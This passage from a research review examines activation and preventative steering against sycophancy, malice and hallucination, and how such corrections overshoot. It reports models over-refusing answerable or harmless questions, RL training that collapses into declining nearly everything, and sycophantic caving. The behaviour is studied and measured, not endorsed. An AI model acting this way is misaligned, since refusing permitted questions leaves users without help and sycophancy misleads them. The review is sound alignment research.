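In Qwen, R-Tuning and TruthRL produced similar hallucination rates, but the R-Tuned model gave about half as many right answers. In Llama, R-Tuning lowered the hallucination rate from 53.1% to 33.5%, but the remaining answers were wrong just as often as before. On average, withholding answers at random would have helped about as much. The TruthRL model declined slightly more questions but lost only about one point of accuracy, so declining often is not by itself a sign of over-correction.

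*Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports that a 3-billion-parameter model got better at abstaining without getting worse on answerable questions. Its training rewards the model both for declining a question and for correctly explaining what the question is missing, so a stock refusal can't earn the full reward.

### Training a steering vector into the weights

CASAL is the method in this group most like preventative steering. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make the effect of a steering vector permanent. The model is asked each question ten times, and a question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. Subtracting the average activations for known questions from those for unknown ones gives a vector that points toward not knowing.

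They then train part of a single layer to move the activations for unknown questions along this vector and those for known questions in the opposite direction. Preventative steering adds the same vector to every example, so it does not move known questions the opposite way.

The researchers trained on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia and tested on questions based on other web pages, to see whether the training generalized.

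| Training | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 35.4% | 15.1% |
| Preference training | 33.8% | 16.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% |

All four methods made the model refuse more questions it could answer. The three standard methods roughly doubled this refusal rate, while CASAL raised it by about four percentage points and reduced hallucination slightly more than they did. The gap was wider on EntityQA, another question set. After fine-tuning on examples, the model refused 29.8% of the EntityQA questions it could answer, compared with 13.8% after CASAL. The paper gives two different rates for the original model on EntityQA, 8.9% and 12.9%, so the size of CASAL's side effect there is uncertain.

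CASAL and ordinary inference-time steering both reduced hallucination, but inference-time steering at late layers lowered accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10%. It is unclear how much of this loss came from refusals. According to the paper's text, refusals rose significantly in the later layers, but according to the caption for the same results, they stayed at only 10% to 15% throughout. If the caption is right, the model mostly gave wrong answers to questions it had known, and counting refusals would not have revealed this.

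Steering every input with the same strength is a plausible cause of over-abstention, though. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that handle both images and text, says this may bias a model toward refusing in general and make it less accurate on answerable questions.

### When declining everything pays

Reinforcement learning can also drive a model into silence through its reward. A common rule gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

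p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 4, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 80%. A model that applied the rule perfectly would answer easy questions and decline to answer hard ones.

Declining every question scores 0, which can be hard to beat. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to evaluate a separate checker that decides which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. On TriviaQA, the checker had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% risk, compared with 20.2% coverage and 23.0% risk for a filter based on the model's own confidence. On another set of questions, the checker did worse than showing no answers.

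Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how training can get stuck at that zero. If most questions are hard, answering loses points on average, so training makes the model less willing to answer. When easy and hard questions depend on the same limited confidence signal, the model becomes less willing to answer the easy ones too. The signal for changing its willingness is proportional to

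q(1 − q)

where q is the probability that it answers. This is 0.25 when q is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when q is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, it has almost no signal to start again. The penalty for straying from the original model shrinks by the same factor, so it doesn't pull the model back either. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, and the training looks successful.

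The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, 94% to 97% of its answers were correct, so it had kept almost all of its knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

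A single run on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues built their training data to produce the collapse and gave the model an explicit choice between answering and refusing at the first token, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. TruthRL used a penalty of only 1 and didn't collapse.

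Preventative steering doesn't reward a model for not answering, so this mechanism wouldn't apply to it. But forcing the steered model to choose an answer would help to explain Chen and Arditi's missing facts. If the model chose correctly, it had learned those facts but wasn't stating them.

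## Is the opposite of a trait a disposition of its own?

Language models can act out the opposite of many traits when prompted, but nobody has shown that subtracting a trait's vector reliably produces that opposite. The result depends partly on the contrast set and probably also on the trait. Sycophancy seems to combine several behaviors, warmth is a partial opposite of malice, and the opposite of hallucination is mostly its absence.

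A disposition is a tendency that appears across unrelated situations. A model that consistently disputes a user's arithmetic but accepts their interpretation of a poem does not have a contrarian disposition.

### Three hypotheses

A trait and its opposite might be two ends of a single axis with neutral behavior between them, as people usually picture introversion and extraversion. Or the trait might have degrees but no opposite. A model can talk more or less like a pirate, for example, but there is no "anti-pirate" way of speaking, only ordinary speech. A trait's name might also cover several behaviors that can change separately. Sycophancy could include praising weak work, giving in on facts and avoiding criticism, and a model could lose one of these habits and keep the others.

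| Hypothesis | Effect of subtracting the trait's vector | What would happen with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Single axis | The trait fades, then its opposite appears and grows | The model becomes contrarian about facts, essays and plans alike |
| Mere absence | The trait fades, and further subtraction adds nothing new until the text breaks down | The model judges claims on their merits and continues to do so |
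| Bundle | Some behaviors change more than others, depending on the vector and the model | The model stops praising essays but still gives way on facts |

Because the trait score stops at zero, telling a single axis from mere absence requires testing for the opposite behavior directly.

### What the contrast set puts at the other end

Suppose a user shares a mediocre business plan. Researchers could build a sycophancy vector by contrasting a gushing reply with a sneering one (the opposite), a fair assessment (neutral), or the model's usual reply (the default), which may already be a little too kind. All three vectors point toward flattery, but the negative of each points toward whichever reply was used as the contrast.

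Researchers' labels for their contrast sets can be misleading. Izawa and colleagues call theirs "neutral", but they prompt for conduct such as being honest and kind or giving only verifiable details. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an evil character with a strongly ethical one rather than an ordinary person. The malice vector in the preventative steering experiments described earlier instead used a default contrast, a plain helpful assistant.

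In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) describe the high and low ends of each trait and use those descriptions to write the prompts for their vectors. The low ends look a lot like early over-correction.

| Trait | Low end of the description |
|---|---|
| Evil | Declines harmful framings and puts the user's safety first |
| Sycophantic | Keeps to accurate positions and disagrees respectfully |
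| Hallucinating | Expresses uncertainty and abstains when evidence is lacking |

Subtracting vectors built this way should push a model toward declining, disagreeing and abstaining. If it did, the result would partly reflect what the researchers wrote in the descriptions, so it would not show that models naturally represent refusal as the opposite of malice.

### An example in two dimensions

Subtracting a trait direction doesn't necessarily lead to the trait's true opposite, even when the direction comes from contrasting the two. Suppose the first coordinate measures deference to the user and the second measures combativeness. A sycophantic model sits at (4, 0), a neutral one at (0, 0) and a contrarian one at (−1, 3). The contrarian model is slightly less deferential than the neutral one but much more combative.

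The vector from the contrarian to the sycophant is

(4, 0) − (−1, 3) = (5, −3)

Subtracting it from the neutral model gives (−5, 3), which matches the contrarian's combativeness but has far less deference. No other coefficient reaches the contrarian either. A coefficient of 0.41 comes closest, leaving a distance of about 2.1, compared with 3.2 before subtraction. A model at (−5, 3) might behave like an extreme contrarian, do something else entirely or produce nonsense, since few texts would have put it there.

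Subtracting the same vector from the sycophantic model does lead exactly to the contrarian. This matters for preventative steering. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the model ended at a − e, the position that fits the data minus the added vector. If the data matches the trait and the coefficient is 1, the same formula in two dimensions gives

trait − (trait − contrast) = contrast

so the model ends up wherever the contrast set is. The table adds a default model that is slightly deferential, at (1, 0).

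| Contrast set | Vector | Neutral model after subtraction | Model after preventative steering on sycophantic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite (−1, 3) | (5, −3) | (−5, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Neutral (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Default (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (1, 0) |

The third column also gives the result of preventative steering on neutral data, because a is then (0, 0).

On this account, training with the vector could make a model contrarian or fair, depending on which kind of answer the vector was built against. Real models didn't follow the one-dimensional formula closely in the malice experiments, so this example shows how the contrast set could matter, but we can't use it to predict how much.

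Research on sentiment, politics and depression suggests that neutral text often lies off the line between two opposites, as it does here. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish a bipolar contrast, such as "This film is wonderful" against "This film is awful", from a unipolar one, such as "This film is wonderful" against "This film lasts two hours". They built vectors from both kinds of contrast in five models, scaled them to the same length and added them to activations from new sentences. They then used a linear classifier to measure how far the activations had moved toward the positive pole.

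The bipolar vector moved them by 0.294 and the unipolar vector by only 0.055. If neutral text lay on the straight line between the poles, the two vectors would have been identical after scaling and had equal effects. Praise presumably differs from a statement of a film's running time partly because it expresses an opinion, which an insult also does.

Some of the gap could be noise. Positive and neutral sentences may differ less than positive and negative ones, and scaling up a small difference also scales up its errors. The experiment measured edited activations, not what the models would have written.

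The same researchers also fitted filters that strengthen whichever side of a contrast an input is already on. Filters fitted to positive and negative text strengthened both kinds of example in all 30 conditions, while filters fitted to positive and neutral text did so in only 7. Comparing positive text with neutral text therefore seems to give little information about where the opposite lies.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found that positive and negative sentiment shared only part of their structure. Their overlap was roughly 0.50 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means the main directions of variation are the same, as they would be for exact mirror images.

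### Evidence for coherent opposites

Models organize personality traits much as people do. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 77 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers in an online quiz. Each rating places a character on a scale between two poles, such as cowardly and brave.

To get the human structure, the researchers correlated every scale with every other across the characters. To get the model's structure, they wrote ten everyday scenarios for each scale and asked the model to respond as characters known for each pole. In one prompt, they asked it to play Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". They used a judge model to discard responses that didn't clearly show either pole. For each scale, they computed a trait vector by subtracting the average activation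 for one pole from the average for the other, then correlated these vectors with each other.

Across 385 scales, the human and model correlations had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. Near-synonyms could have raised this figure, since people and models would both treat them alike, but removing comparisons between them lowered it only to 0.71. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the scales produced a correlation nearly as high.

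Two axes accounted for 59% of the variation among the vectors. One separated traits such as knowledgeable and precise from ignorant and vague, and the other separated traits such as warm and kind from cold and cruel. Psychologists had found similar axes of competence and warmth in human judgments by 1968. The vectors also generalized to text the model had not written. When the researchers used them to score quotations from 256 other characters, the typical correlation with human ratings of those characters was 0.33 across all the scales.

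This is good evidence that traits such as kindness and cruelty are related in the model's activations in roughly the way people would expect. It's weaker evidence about steering, since Geng and colleagues studied one model and didn't test whether it uses these directions when it writes.

### Why two poles don't make two dispositions

A vector built from two poles is only the difference between them, so it can't show whether each pole is a disposition. In the two-dimensional example, the poles (4, 0) and (−1, 3) give the vector (5, −3). The poles (5, −3) and (0, 0) give the same vector, although the second pole is neutral. Every correlation Geng and colleagues calculated would be the same in either case.

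The human ratings have a similar limitation. A volunteer who moves a slider away from "brave" necessarily moves it toward "cowardly", even if the character is just not especially brave.

With prompts that named both a character and a trait, the model produced enough clear examples of both poles for 385 of 402 scales. Four people labeled a sample of the responses. Among those the judge had kept, they chose the intended pole for 79% and the opposite pole for 6%. So the model can perform both poles on request, but that is different from having a tendency that subtraction can bring out without any request.

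Prompts also affect which poles a model produces. On 54 scales with one harmful pole, prompts that named the trait but no character produced too few examples of that pole in 18 cases, while prompts that named both the trait and a character produced enough in all 54. When a model fails to produce the opposite of a trait, the cause may therefore be the prompt or the model's safety training rather than a gap in what the model represents.

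*Persona Non Grata* (2026) illustrates how easily researchers assume that a trait and its opposite are mirror images. It builds its vectors by contrasting sentences that show a high level of a personality trait with sentences that show a low level, then reverses the conscientiousness vector to create a persona with low conscientiousness. This is more defensible than reversing a vector built against neutral text, because the contrast set does show low conscientiousness. But as the two-dimensional example shows, the reversed vector leads from an ordinary model to the low pole only if that model lies on the line between the high and low poles.

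### Evidence against a mirror image

If agreeing and challenging were opposite ends of one axis, roles that avoid conflict should make a model more sycophantic, just as critical roles make it less so. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested this with vectors for three such roles: Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. In Gemma 2 27B, which chose the sycophantic answer 59.7% of the time and so had room to rise, the three vectors raised the average sycophancy measure by only 0.031. Random vectors, at the strength used for the critical roles, shifted it by 0.15. Peacekeeper had no significant effect in any of three test runs, and Collaborator had a small effect in two of them.

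Qwen 3 32B was a poor test, because it was already sycophantic 84% of the time and the Pacifist vector reduced its text to repetition. Steering toward two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it. Qwen's result doesn't fit a single axis, though random vectors also tended to reduce its sycophancy, so disruption may account for some of the effect.

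Every role vector had a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17 with the ordinary sycophancy vector, and in Gemma the cosines for the critical roles weren't negative. A vector for a critical role is roughly an "opposite minus default" vector for sycophancy, so if sycophancy and its opposite lay on a single axis, the cosine should be near −1.

These angles probably understate the relationship. The sycophancy vector came from the end of multiple-choice prompts and the role vectors came from role-played responses, and a difference in format can separate vectors with related meanings. The default model was also hardly neutral, because it was already sycophantic.

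In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a separate vector for each end of each Big Five dimension, a standard set of personality dimensions. A judge rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the model showed the trait named in each row at different steering coefficients.

| Trait steered and rated | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
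| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The two ends of a dimension responded differently. At a coefficient of 2, the nervous vector raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8, but the self-interested vector raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. Calmness and compassion started above 90, so they had little room to rise. This is evidence against equal pushes in either direction having equal effects, but it doesn't rule out a single axis. A model that starts near the calm end would show the same pattern, and so would one whose safety training makes selfishness harder to induce.

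Other results from Feng and colleagues favor the view that opposite traits are two ends of one axis. Vectors for opposite traits had strongly negative cosines, and scores on an adapted personality questionnaire changed almost linearly for most traits as the coefficient went from −1 to 2. But the method of computing the vectors may have produced the negative cosines. It subtracts responses to prompts that suppress the trait, and a prompt that suppresses being outgoing probably describes someone solitary. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the poles from each other gives vectors of (5, −3) and (−5, 3), which have a cosine of −1, while the same poles measured from neutral have a cosine of only −0.32.

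Zeng and colleagues looked at a much wider range of traits. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 for it and steering raised the average score by no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, and intractable if the score started low and barely changed or if they couldn't build a usable vector for the trait.

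| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5, plus evil |

Natural traits included trustworthiness, empathy and a willingness to admit uncertainty, while sycophancy and hallucination were among the easiest traits to increase. For many bad traits, then, the obvious good opposite may just be how the model already behaves, which is closer to lacking the bad trait than to an opposite extreme. Adding more of a natural trait usually changed little, and in gpt-oss-20b it lowered the empathy score by about 8 points.

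The map has two limits. Zeng and colleagues used only positive coefficients, so they didn't test the negative direction for any trait. Their scores also have a ceiling, so a model too empathetic to be useful would still score close to 100.

A model may still have a trait labeled "intractable." gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil responses needed to build a vector, but a version fine-tuned to be amoral wrote them. Adding the resulting vector to the original model raised its malice score as high as 61.6. Similarly, the opposite of a trait might exist even if researchers fail to elicit it, and finding it might require a different method.

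Some effects of steering are also inconsistent with two behaviors lying on the same axis. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors changed 67 behaviors in three models. If two behaviors lay on the same axis, steering toward either one would change the other in the same direction, whether up or down. Among pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18% to 26% had one increase and one decrease. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

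These pairs were different behaviors rather than two ends of one trait, so they are indirect evidence. Similarity in direction between two vectors was also a poor guide to these side effects, explaining at most 23% of their variation. One broad pattern, between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64%, so what looks like the opposite of a trait could sometimes be little more than a shorter answer.

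### Sycophancy, malice and hallucination

For sycophancy, the bundle hypothesis fits best. Conflict-avoiding roles don't reliably increase it, critical roles reduce it along directions almost unrelated to the standard vector, and models separate deferential agreement from both genuine agreement and praise. Contrarianism may well be a disposition that models can adopt, since they can play the role of "Devil's Advocate", but it seems to have its own direction. A vector built by contrasting sycophantic answers with ones that disagree could still push a model partly toward contrarianism, because disagreement would be at the vector's other end.

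Malice is the trait most likely to have a meaningful opposite. Geng and colleagues found that scales such as cruel–kind and vengeful–forgiving belong to the warmth axis, and earlier work found that "evil" and "nurturing" vectors have roughly opposite effects. But malice also involves deception and an intent to harm, and the opposite of intending harm is usually just not intending it. These parts can change separately from rudeness. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that an early stage of OLMo-3-7B's instruction training made the model harder to steer toward impoliteness, but malice became harder to evoke only after preference training.

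An ordinary assistant also starts close to the kind end. Feng and colleagues' model scored 90.8 for compassion before any steering, so pushing it further from malice would probably change its tone slightly before it changed much else. Flattery is not the opposite of malice, since the malice vector also protected against learned sycophancy.

The opposite of hallucination is most naturally described as the absence of hallucination, because no single behavior is right in every case. A model should answer when it has learned the relevant facts and otherwise say that it doesn't know. The opposite of a person who makes things up is someone knowledgeable and precise, but a steering vector is unlikely to supply facts that a model never learned. It can more easily make the model answer less often.

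The research on abstention found that abstaining has its own directions in some models. Subtracting a hallucination vector could therefore cause over-hedging if the contrast set contained many abstentions. This would again result from the choice of contrast set, so a set of correct, confident answers might not have the same effect.

These judgments are tentative, and the one about hallucination is based more on the word's meaning than on measurements. A trait could also have a different structure in another model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that even within a single model, different ways of eliciting a persona recovered different facets of it. Vectors from early in training had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final vector but could still steer the finished model. Several quite different directions can raise the same trait score, and steering with their negatives need not produce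 the same behavior.

### The missing experiment

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues came closest to the experiment that would settle this when they compared positive-minus-opposite with positive-minus-neutral vectors. For persona traits, the more revealing comparison would be between trait-minus-neutral and opposite-minus-neutral vectors:

1. Choose questions and write three kinds of response to each: one showing the trait, one neutral and one showing the opposite. For sycophancy, the neutral responses should judge each claim on its merits, so they should agree with users who are right and disagree with those who are wrong.
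2. Split the neutral responses into two halves and use a different half for each vector. If both vectors subtracted the same average, random errors in that average would make them look more alike than they are.
3. Measure the cosine between the two vectors. A value near −1 would support a single axis, and a value near 0 would suggest that the opposite is something separate. To see how much noise lowers the figure, the researchers would also need to compare vectors for the same pole built from different questions.
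4. Subtract the trait vector from the original model and, separately, add the opposite vector. Choose strengths that lower the trait by the same amount while the text stays coherent, and include random vectors as a control.
5. Test behavior in settings unrelated to the questions used to build the vectors.

The last step matters most. If the vectors were built from political opinions, for example, the tests would need users to share poems, propose travel plans or state correct sums. If the single-axis hypothesis is right, subtracting the trait vector would make the model contrarian in all of these settings, much as adding the opposite vector would. If the mere-absence hypothesis is right, subtracting the trait vector would leave the model fair in all of them, while adding the opposite vector would make it combative. If the trait is a bundle, the results would be mixed, and the model might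 comment more harshly on poems but handle sums as before.

Repeating the test with preventative steering would show whether its results carry over to training. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on the same sycophantic data, adding a trait-minus-neutral vector to some and a trait-minus-opposite vector to others, and then remove the vectors. If only the copies trained with the trait-minus-opposite vector became contrarian, the choice of contrast set would be responsible. If both groups did, the way researchers build the vector would not fully explain the contrarianism.

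## How can over-correction be detected and limited?

Developers can detect over-correction by testing each trait in both directions, including cases where the model should agree, help or answer. Limiting it is harder. Researchers have tried most of the proposed remedies only at inference time, and the gains have been small or confined to certain kinds of question.

### Testing both sides

| Trait | Cases where the trait does harm | Cases where the related behavior is right |
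|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user states a false claim, or objects without evidence | The user states a true claim, or offers a valid correction |
| Malice | Harmful requests | Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous |
| Hallucination | Questions the model can't answer, such as ones about invented people | Questions the original model answered correctly |

Selective steering improves behavior in the middle column and leaves the last column unchanged. Buchan's pairs of opposing claims are a good model for this kind of test.

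A single score that counts both good and bad changes of answer as sycophancy can hide over-correction. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the SycEval benchmark counts both abandoning a right answer and correcting a wrong one toward its overall sycophancy rate, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether seven assistants could accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, and found that a model's willingness to change its answer didn't by itself make it selective about which suggestions it accepted.

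*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures how often harmful requests get past a model's safeguards and how many of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest the model refuses. It identifies those refusals by matching stock phrases, so it would miss a lecture attached to a helpful answer.

Each side also needs more than one test. After strong steering against hallucination, Tang and colleagues' two Qwen models complied with few HarmBench requests but still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. Scores on MMLU, a general ability test, varied by at most 2.1 points within any set of runs, so they would not have revealed the change in refusals.

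A test with eight true claims could easily miss a drop in agreement as large as the one Buchan found, but a test with 20 would miss it only about 5% of the time if the failures are independent.

### Separating the user's influence from other causes

A model may change its answer even when nobody objects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) controls for this by replaying the same conversation with and without one line from the user. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time with the line deleted. Without this control, those changes would have been attributed to the user.

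For questions with a right answer, the researchers also recorded whether each change was toward or away from it. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points, and usually reworked the problem first. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often, by 16.5 points, and mostly without showing any new work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish these behaviors.

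One of their scripted lines supports the model's answer instead of disputing it. This line is useful for detecting a contrarian model, which should become less likely to keep an answer once the user endorses it. When the researchers started the conversation from an answer the model rarely gave, the supporting line made eight of ten models more likely to keep it.

The wording of a user's pushback can change which models look sycophantic. Ten models were ranked by sycophancy when users stated an opinion and again when users challenged the answer without giving one, and the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers rose by 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but by 4.7 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. A model steered against one kind of pressure should therefore also be tested on the other.

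Pressure can also make a model favor the word "no". Huang and Zhang asked models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one. Under pressure, answers shifted clearly toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, and toward "yes" in nine. Asking each question both ways helps distinguish a bias toward "no" from real disagreement.

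### Choosing the models to compare

Testing a preventatively steered model requires at least three comparisons, all with the vector removed.

| Compare the steered model with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The original model | Whether behavior moved past its baseline |
| A model fine-tuned on the same data without steering | What adding the vector changed |
| A model fine-tuned with a random vector of equal length | Whether the vector's direction mattered |

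Some results are impossible to interpret without a comparison to the original model. For example, the large rise in refusals that Tang and colleagues found could reflect new caution or could only undo damage from the hallucination data.

One random vector may not be enough, since random vectors varied widely in their effect on Qwen's sycophancy in *Playing Devil's Advocate*.

### When does pushback improve accuracy?

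Lee's *Room to Reconsider* gives a simple way to weigh a model's bad changes of answer against its good ones. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then expressed doubt about each answer as the user, without giving a reason. A model "caved" if it abandoned a right answer, and corrected itself if it replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The model gains (1 − a)c right answers and loses ak, so

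change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a was 0.66, c was 0.432 and k was 0.136:

(0.34 × 0.432) − (0.66 × 0.136) = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057

Out of 1,000 questions, the model corrected about 147 wrong answers and abandoned about 90 right ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that counted only caving would have recorded about 90 failures and missed the gain in accuracy.

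Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

a = c / (c + k)

Pushback helps a model whose initial accuracy is below the break-even level, which is about 76% in the example. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, OLMo-2-7B started at 76.6%, slightly above its break-even level of 74.2%. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although the 95% interval (−4.8 to +2.4) includes zero.

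The rule takes c and k as given and doesn't predict them. Lee's test challenges every answer, right or wrong. Real users probably object more often when the model is wrong, so the relevant value of a is the model's accuracy on the answers they dispute. If that is lower than its overall accuracy, losing the ability to correct itself does more harm than the test suggests.

The same arithmetic can judge a remedy. If steering reduces caving from k to k′ and correction from c to c′, its effect on accuracy after pushback is

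a(k − k′) − (1 − a)(c − c′)

The first term counts the right answers it saves, and the second counts the corrections it prevents.

### Giving the model room to think

Lee found that longer replies mostly increased self-correction and had much less effect on caving.

| Model and questions | Reply limit, in tokens | Caved (%) | Corrected (%) | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
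| | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |

Reply length also changed which models looked sycophantic. When the models had to answer the challenge immediately, OLMo never caved, while Qwen3-4B caved 6.1% of the time. With full replies, OLMo caved more often than Qwen3-4B. OLMo also never corrected a wrong answer when it had to reply immediately, so its apparent firmness wasn't good judgment.

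To test whether correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones had a common cause, Lee trained a classifier on activations recorded just after the challenge to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then applied it to right answers. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, so a general tendency to change answers may have driven both behaviors. With full replies, it did not usefully improve on predictions based on the model's initial confidence. A short-answer test could therefore make steering look more indiscriminate than it would be in ordinary conversation.

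Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar benefit from reasoning, but only on some questions. They told 23 open models that several other models agreed on a different answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Five prompting methods that demanded an immediate answer all fell close to a single trade-off line between keeping right answers and accepting valid corrections. The strongest published method raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of valid corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

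Reasoning before answering improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On hard science questions and obscure facts, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Longer reasoning gives a model independent evidence about an algebra problem, but not about a birth date it never learned.

### Steering only where it is needed

Lee's steering experiment shows why caving, or abandoning a right answer, is a poor target on its own. Lee steered Qwen3-4B with a vector pointing from activations on right answers the model abandoned toward activations on right answers it kept. Caving fell from 6.1% to 0.0%, but correction of wrong first answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. If about 66% of first answers were right, as in the main runs, the drop in caving added 4.0 points of accuracy and the drop in correction removed 4.2. This is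 consistent with Lee's finding of no overall change in accuracy.

One option is to steer only when the model's first answer is right. On Qwen3-4B, this gained 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which answers were right, but at most 0.4 with the best available estimate, even though that estimate ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time. Steering pushes the model to keep any wrong answer that the estimate misclassifies as right. On Qwen3-8B, the gains were 1.5 points with perfect knowledge and 1.0 with the estimate.

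These results may be too pessimistic because Lee made the Qwen models answer immediately, which is when caving and correction are most closely linked. Lee allowed OLMo replies of up to 256 tokens, but steering it with the vector worked no better than steering it with a random one.

Gating is easier when the model can recognize the unwanted behavior from the text itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that steer toward refusal only when a request looks harmful, or steer more strongly in that case. *PatchBench* (2026) includes a control method that steers every request the same way, and finds that it produces many refusals of harmful prompts but noticeably worse responses to harmless ones.

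*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also selects which numbers in the residual stream to change. It first keeps only the numbers that reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text. While the model writes, it steers each of these only if its current value is more typical of toxic text than of non-toxic text. Suppose one number averages 4 in toxic text and 1 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both. The method would change a value of 3.5 but leave a value of 1 alone, since lowering it further would only take it outside its normal range.

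On Gemma-3-4B, an existing method that adjusts steering token by token lowered the rate of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48% within the same limit on capability loss. Fereidouni and colleagues measured that loss with MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia text. They didn't test whether the model could still quote an insult for a content moderator, for example, so the method may suppress legitimate uses of toxic language.

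### Removing the overlap between two directions

Ma and colleagues tried to reduce yielding to pressure without reducing updating on evidence. They had found that the directions for the two behaviors pointed partly the same way, so they removed the overlap before steering. If u is the yielding direction and w the updating direction, both of length one and separated by an angle θ, the adjusted yielding direction is

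u′ = u − (cos θ)w

The vector u′ is at right angles to w, so subtracting it doesn't move the model along the updating direction. It also weakens the push against yielding. If the cosine between u and w is 0.6, the push along u falls to 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of its original size.

The researchers tested 36 settings on TruthfulQA, combining four models, three places to steer and three objectives. They called a setting selective if yielding didn't increase and updating improved whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's claim. Removing the overlap raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10.

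| Model | Selective settings before | Selective settings after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 1 |

The doubled count of selective settings overstates the improvement. The test had only 120 questions, so one changed answer could make a setting selective. In Qwen3's only selective setting, yielding stayed the same and updating improved by one question under each kind of evidence. The best result came from Gemma, where yielding fell by 10.3 points and updating rose by 6.2 and 9.9 points under the two kinds of evidence, but that setting used the original directions, from which the overlap had not been removed.

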